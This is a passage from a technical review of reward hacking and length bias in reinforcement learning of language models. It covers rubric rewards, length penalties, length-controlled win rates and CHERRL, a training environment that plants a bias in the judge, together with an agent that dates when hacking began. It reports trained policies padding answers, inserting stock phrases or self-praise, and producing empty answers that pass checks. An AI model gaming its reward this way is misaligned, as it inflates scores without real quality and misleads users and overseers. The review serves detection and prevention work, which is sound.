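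The judges' instructions may also have made the trained model look worse. Judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On the factual correctness scale, one or two minor errors earn a 5 and five or more false claims earn a 1, regardless of how many claims the response makes. As responses met more presence-based criteria, they contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The lower correctness ratings may therefore come mostly from responses making more claims rather than less reliable ones, though a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements.

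The decline was much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where responses became only 1.7 times as long. The prompts themselves are a more likely reason than HealthBench's rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues associate the weaker effects with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 per cent of their weight to correctness and constraints, but those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in the table, because the policy had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics and the judges saw no rubric.

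### How much of the extra length is useful?

Longer answers can also score higher because they include something that was missing. The experiments in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) show how hard it is to separate the effect of added content from the effect of length. The researchers trained models to write instructions for everyday goals, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. The prompt gives the goal, the available materials and the number of steps, and asks for one concise sentence per step. A judge model with 8 billion parameters compares the response with reference instructions and looks for a critical failure, such as an omission or vague step that would stop someone from reaching the goal. The response gets 1 if the judge finds none and 0 otherwise.

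This reward doesn't pay for each item separately, but every added detail might remove an omission. To prevent padding, the researchers added a reward for correct formatting and another for length. If $r$ is the response's length divided by the reference length, the length reward is

$$R_{\text{len}}=\begin{cases}1 & |r-1|\le 0.2\\[2pt] \exp\!\left(-5\,\dfrac{|r-1|-0.2}{0.8}\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

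The table gives the percentage of instructions without a critical failure, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The references average 97 tokens.

| Model | Before training | Trained with the length reward | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 (98) | 54.4 (130) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 (97) | 67.0 (149) |

Without the length reward, the 8B model gained another 18 points in average success and wrote 1.53 times as much as the references. A response of that length would earn only 0.13 from the length reward, a loss of 0.87. This loss is far larger than the 0.18 gain in average success, so the length reward was strong enough to remove the incentive to write longer answers.

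Chang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to length gaming, and two of their findings support this. In early tests, rewriting instructions to be wordier could raise their scores, even though the rewrites were meant to add no information. In outputs from seven models, each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference was also associated with about 1.5 per cent higher odds of passing, after controlling for topic, number of steps and number of materials. If that relation held for the trained models, the extra length alone would raise the 8B model's score from 48.6 to about 68 and the 4B model's from 43.5 to about 56, both close to their actual scores.

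But useful content, as well as padding, helps explain why longer answers succeed more often. In the slow-cooker example, a model failed because it left out the cooking times and heat settings. Adding "on high for 15 minutes" makes the instructions both longer and usable. Some of the 18 points could therefore be real improvement, even if the longer answers ignored the request for concise steps.

The published results don't show how much of the longer answers' extra score comes from content and how much from wordiness. The researchers describe the runs without the length reward as preliminary, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore only the runs with it. The 8B model gained 8.8 and 8.0 points under those judges, compared with 10.1 under the training judge, so most of the gain at a controlled length does not depend on the training judge. One test would be to shorten the longer answers to the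 reference length without removing any facts, then score them again. Scores that stayed near 67 would suggest that the extra points came from content, while a drop to about 49 would suggest that most of the gain came from a preference for wordiness.

### Extra emotion words

The incentive is easier to see when the answer is a list. In *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model watches a video and names the emotions a person shows. The scoring method groups similar words, so adding synonyms doesn't lower the score, and each extra word is another chance to match the correct list. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote long lists with many redundant words.

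Lian and colleagues tried three penalties that multiply the accuracy reward when the model's list is longer than the correct one. In the table below, $m$ is the number of words in the correct list and $n$ is the number the model writes. The third column shows how much of the reward remains when $m = 4$ and $n = 8$.

| Penalty | Multiplier | Multiplier for 8 words instead of 4 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
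| Strict | $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.20 | 67.60 |
| Proportional | $m/n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| Logarithmic | $\log m/\log n$ | 0.67 | 68.05 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |

All three versions stopped the overlong lists, though the reward deteriorated during training with the strict version. The score fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points, but extra words inflate this score, so it would probably drop a little with shorter answers even if the model recognised emotions just as well as before.

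Lian and colleagues recommend the proportional or logarithmic penalty and describe the logarithmic one as the mildest. But it is the harshest when the correct list has only one word. Because $\log 1$ is zero, any list of two or more words gets no reward in that case, while the other penalties would still give a two-word list half the reward.

### Removing criteria at random

A length term limits how much a policy can add, but doesn't help it choose what to include. Other remedies change the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, keeping at least three criteria, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns credit only some of the time. The same criteria remain for all rollouts of a prompt, so their scores are still comparable.

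Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the trained models' responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The table shows the 8B model's highest score from Claude, its average score from Claude over steps 400 to 600, and the percentage of criteria in those steps for which only GPT-4o-mini gave credit.

| Criteria removed | Medical peak | Medical late average | Undeserved credit | Science peak | Science late average | Undeserved credit |
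|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Removing half the criteria (dropout) raised the late average by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, mostly by slowing the decline after the peak. A developer who can run occasional checks with a stronger judge would do better to stop near the peak, with or without dropout. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout.

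Large amounts of undeserved credit also remained, partly because many criteria repeat one another, so removing one leaves a near copy in place. Removing similar criteria together raised the 8B model's late average by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. But removing 60 per cent of the criteria in medicine lowered the score by 0.5 points compared with no dropout. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differed most, lowered it by 1.2. Almost all of these figures come from single training runs.

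Dropout has no obvious effect on the incentive to cover more. In the tablecloth example, there are 20 ways to keep three of the six criteria. The padded answer scores higher in 15 of them, the same in four and lower in one. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout on average changes only the scale of a response's advantage.

The experiment doesn't show whether dropout shortens answers. Without dropout, every response late in science training reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. With dropout, the outputs were more varied, but the study reports no comparable lengths. The stronger judge also graded with a rubric, so it could detect undeserved credit but not everything the rubric left out.

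### Testing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before the policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. One language model writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The verifier checks that the response gets full credit, and a separate judge confirms that the defect makes it substantially worse.
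3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision replaces the old rubric if the bad response now loses credit and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.

A rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer is Paris. A response that puts Paris in Asia would get full credit, so the method adds a check on the city's location. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

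The revised rubrics more often gave the higher score to whichever of two responses a benchmark labelled as better. Their accuracy averaged 77.1 per cent over nine test sets, compared with 70.1 for the first version and 74.0 for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed (on one benchmark the average went from 4.36 to 4.66), so the improvement didn't come from listing more things to mention.

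Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with these rubrics. Their method had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style, but some of the improvement seems to have come with longer answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 11.9 points without length adjustment and by 4.7 with it. For Qwen2.5-3B, the two gains were almost equal.

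The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they did not follow a policy through long training to see whether it found new weaknesses. The method also needs many language-model calls for each prompt, and if the judge that confirms defects makes a mistake, a bad criterion can enter the rubric. The method can add a check for a particular false statement, but the policy may later make a different false statement.

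### Negative criteria and changing rubrics

A developer can also add the same criteria against known faults to every rubric. AdvancedIF did this after its policy began to claim that it had followed all the instructions. The weights must be set carefully. In the tablecloth example, the short answer wins only if the criterion against harmful advice is worth more than 4 points. With a weight of 5, the short answer scores 10 out of 14 and the padded one 9 out of 14. A separate deduction for each error would also penalize errors after the first, as long as the verifier can find them.

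Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that such criteria take work to write. The criteria can also fail when the rest of the reward favors the opposite behavior, as happened with conciseness in the runs described earlier.

Another possibility is to update rubrics during training, since a fixed list can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. Some methods compare pairs of responses and write new criteria based on the differences. This could catch padding once it becomes common. It could also make padding worse, because if the better response in a pair happens to mention an extra fact, the new criterion may reward mentioning that fact. The audio-reasoning study described earlier used evolving rubrics and still needed a length term to stop the reasoning from getting longer.

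## Telling better answers from longer ones

A policy's reward and response length often rise together during training, as in the *How2Everything* experiments. These trends don't show whether the answers improved, because the extra text may add useful content or only raise the score.

To tell whether a new policy's answers are better or only longer, a developer has to change one thing at a time. They can compare answers of equal length from the old and new policies, or two versions of one answer that differ only in length. The scorer should not be the one that supplied the training reward, because the policy has adapted to that scorer's mistakes.

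### Correcting win rates for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used correction for length. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answers. This score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 per cent when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

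Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the model's answer wins is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across prompts. The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline, the second is the effect of length, and the third allows for the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts.

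Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half the prompts and 400 tokens longer on the other half. The judge prefers them in 40 per cent of cases in the first half and 60 per cent in the second, so the raw win rate is 50 per cent. The length differences have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, so the tanh term is 0 in the first half and tanh 2, or 0.96, in the second. If all prompts are equally difficult, the regression fits these results with a model term of −0.41 and a length coefficient of 0.84. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted model gives a prediction of $\sigma(-0.41)$ on every prompt, so the length-controlled win rate is 40 per cent.

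The calculation works only if the length difference varies between prompts. If every answer were 400 tokens longer than the baseline's, the regression could not separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage.

With the correction, the win rates for the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo were 41.9 and 51.6 per cent, a much narrower range than without it. The model rankings also agreed better with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate. The models that fell furthest were open models trained with human feedback, which fits the suspicion that some of their earlier success came from longer answers.

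The correction can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, so the win rate rose from 3.7 per cent before correction to 25.9 per cent after it. Penalising the size of the length coefficient reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the raw figure.

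### Later versions of the correction

Length could also influence the human votes that served as the standard. A few months later, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar control to the Chatbot Arena votes, covering length and Markdown formatting, and the ranking changed. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on human comparisons, which controls for length, formatting and loading time.

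The regression is also used beyond win rates. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) includes length as a variable in a linear regression on individual judge scores. *SP^2DPO* (2026) still reports the original measure, alongside the raw win rate. Reporting both is useful because a large gap between them means the result depends on how much credit an answer should get for its length.

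All these controls rely on observational data, so a stylistic feature may correlate with real quality. Arena, as the ranking is now called, acknowledges this limitation for its sentiment control.

### When length makes the answer better

In the worked example, the judge may have preferred the longer answers because they were long, or the model may have written more on prompts where it had more useful information to give. Both cases would produce the same numbers, and the regression would remove the advantage in both.

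Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that LLM judges favour longer responses mainly because they tend to contain more information. When they pasted three copies of a GPT-4 answer together, the tripled version's win rate against the single copy was below 50 per cent, so the judge was not simply rewarding length.

They propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five references for each prompt, in ranges of 200 words from 0–200 up to 800–1,000, and the evaluation uses the one whose range contains the answer's length. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that GPT-4 won under three different instructions, according to human raters and to a GPT-4 judge:

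| Instruction | People, original reference | Judge, original reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled figures with the human ratings in the first column and conclude that the correction is unreliable. This comparison is unfair because the human raters saw answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled figures are predictions for answers of equal length. The length-controlled figures differ from the first column by 16.4 points on average, but from the human ratings with matched references by only 5.7.

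The last row still supports the objection. People preferred those answers 58.9 per cent of the time even against references of similar length, while the length-controlled win rate was slightly below 50 per cent. The correction therefore hid an improvement that didn't depend on length. The correction may have had too few pairs of similar length to learn from, because the instruction made most answers long.

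### Matched lengths

Matching avoids this extrapolation because the judge sees two answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues used it to test whether direct preference optimisation had improved Tülu 2 models or only lengthened their answers:

| Model size | Average words before and after | Gain, original reference (points) | Gain, matched reference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
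| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Most of the gain remained when the references had similar lengths. The two columns use different opponents, so their ratio only roughly indicates how much of the improvement came from content.

The matching is also rough, because answers of 210 and 390 words fall in the same range. More fundamentally, a matched comparison can't show that both answers are too long. If a question needs only one sentence, a 600-word answer is still compared with a 600-word reference and can win half the time, although a user would prefer the sentence.

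Even when two answers are the same length, a judge may not reward the correct one, since the other can pack in more claims. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that compare answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65 per cent when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32 per cent of comparisons, but only slightly above chance when it was the wrong choice in half.

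### Edits that change only length

Editing a single answer gives a cleaner test of the reward model. If it scores a longer version with the same content higher, the extra words caused the increase. But a language model asked to change one feature of an answer usually changes others too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this with a film review full of typos. They asked GPT-4o to change the review only so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made the first letter appear to be worth two points. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the corrected version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had no effect.

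Their method always compares two rewritten versions. To measure the effect of length on the reward $R$ of a long response $y$, they compute

$$R\big(\mathrm{lengthen}(\mathrm{shorten}(y))\big)-R\big(\mathrm{shorten}(y)\big).$$

Corrections that GPT-4o makes in every rewrite cancel out. Across several leading reward models, the measured effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that such comparisons may be the main source of reported length bias. A small average effect can still matter in training, because GRPO enlarges small reward differences when the rollouts in a group are otherwise tied.

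The method assumes that rewriting errors don't depend on the direction of the change. This is doubtful for length, since a model tends to add facts when it lengthens a text and drop them when it shortens one. Removing a feature also seems to be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge gave direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 for adding a feature and 7.97 for removing one. A procedure that first located the relevant evidence in the text raised the removal score to 9.32.

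Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to produce longer versions of responses, and the models they tested preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of cases. But their example shows that lengthening a response can also add content. The original sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, and someone who prefers it may want those details.

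### Human ratings of usefulness

For each feature they tested, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers. These judgements are a better standard than assuming that people never want the longer version. Across five features, including jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. Among language-model judges, disagreement was highest for length and vagueness.

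Human ratings reflect whether the extra text was worth reading, but they also show length bias. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue systems, measured a preference for longer responses of 12.9 per cent among people and 17.3 per cent among language-model judges. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Scoring each dimension separately improved the language-model judges' ratings, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly change the crowd workers' ratings.

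No single method here both isolates length and measures usefulness. Developers can use edited pairs to test the scorer before training starts. Matched pairs show whether the new policy gives better answers at the same length. People who compare the full answers can judge whether the added length was worth it, if someone has checked the facts for them. If the new policy's answers win both in full and after an editor has cut them to the old policy's length without losing facts, the improvement is hard to attribute to length.

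### Planting a known bias in the judge

These comparisons assess a policy at one moment. To study when hacking begins, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a training environment with a known fault in the reward. One judge scores each response against its rubric. A second judge looks only for a planted feature, such as a stock phrase, and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The policy is rewarded with

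$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is the second judge's result. Because the environment records both parts, researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus without improving the answer.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions, planting one of four preferences in each run: particular words, a tone, a format or self-praise. Length was not among them. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They placed its onset at the first step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the planted feature had both passed a threshold. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result:

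| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Agent's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| "Feel free" phrases | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| "Empower" and related words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

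The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, and a value of 1 means no association. Within each task, the policy found features with higher ratios sooner, plausibly because training on the rubric already reinforces whatever good answers tend to contain. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 also moved the onset of the "feel free" phrases from step 133 to step 70.

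After that, the more easily the policy could produce a shortcut, the faster it spread. The share of top-scoring responses with "feel free" phrases rose from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps, while the share with the three-part format took 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent. When asked directly, the original model produced the format in only 66 per cent of attempts, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

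If these patterns hold for length, a policy should exploit length early and quickly, because complete answers are often longer and any model can write more. CHERRL would be a good way to test this.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. The agent is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It samples early and late checkpoints to look for a suspicious change, measures how common that change is at steps in between, and searches more closely around the steps where it becomes more common.

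The table's last column shows its estimates with Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model. They were off by 20 steps on average. The errors totaled 120 steps, 82 of which came from the format run, where the shortcut spread gradually. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had total errors of 198 to 420 steps, depending on the underlying model. A simpler monitor that read 16 evenly spaced checkpoints missed three of the six cases.

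In the health run where the planted shortcut was self-praise, one of the detectors, Claude Code with a Haiku model, blamed length inflation instead. It put the onset at step 158, about 300 steps before the shortcut took hold. The responses may really have been getting longer by then, since the clean judge can have a length bias too.

The evaluation covered only the six runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. The agent also had the complete log, which made its task easier than raising an alarm during training.

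### What to log during training

A developer without a planted bias can't observe the bonus directly, but four kinds of measurement cover much of the same ground. It helps to take them on the same prompts at every checkpoint:

- **Each aspect separately.** Log its average before weighting and how much it varies within groups, since GRPO learns only from that variation.
- **The length distribution.** An average of 1,000 tokens could mean that every response has about 1,000, or that half have 100 and half have 1,900. The median and the longest 5 per cent show the difference, and separate figures for correct and wrong answers show where growth occurs.
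- **The share of cut-off responses.** When many responses reach the token limit, average length stops rising even if the policy would write more.
- **Scores from an outside judge.** This judge should come from a different model family and not see the training rubric. Two judges can differ in strictness from the start, so the warning sign is a gap that widens.

The exploitation rate and self-internalization gap described earlier can supplement these measurements when training uses rubrics. The most informative patterns combine several curves:

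| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Training and outside scores rise, length is steady | Real improvement | Tests with fixed answers |
| Training and outside scores rise, length rises | Useful detail or a shared length bias | Matched-length comparison |
| Training score rises, outside score stalls or falls | Reward hacking | Read the highest-scoring responses |
| Coverage rises, conciseness and accuracy fall | Padding to collect credit | Count false and irrelevant claims |
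| Constraint score rises, median length and outside score fall | Empty answers that pass the checks | Judge the answer without the constraints |
| Length score nears its maximum, correctness falls | Accuracy traded for brevity | Gate the length reward |
| Median is steady, longest responses and cut-offs grow | Repetition or unfinished work on hard prompts | Read the cut-off responses |

An outside judge can miss damage that a more specific test detects. In the CHERRL run that planted self-praise in instruction following, the policy's score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench but went from 10.3 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers. Feuer et al. (2025) likewise found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following.

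When the curves suggest a problem, a developer can do the agent's search by hand. They read recent high-scoring responses to identify a possible shortcut, count how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then read more closely around the point where the count rises. Checking only the beginning and end of training can miss when the shortcut began. In an exploratory test, one version of the agent did this and dated the start of the "empower" shortcut to step 631, the final checkpoint, although it had begun around step 116.
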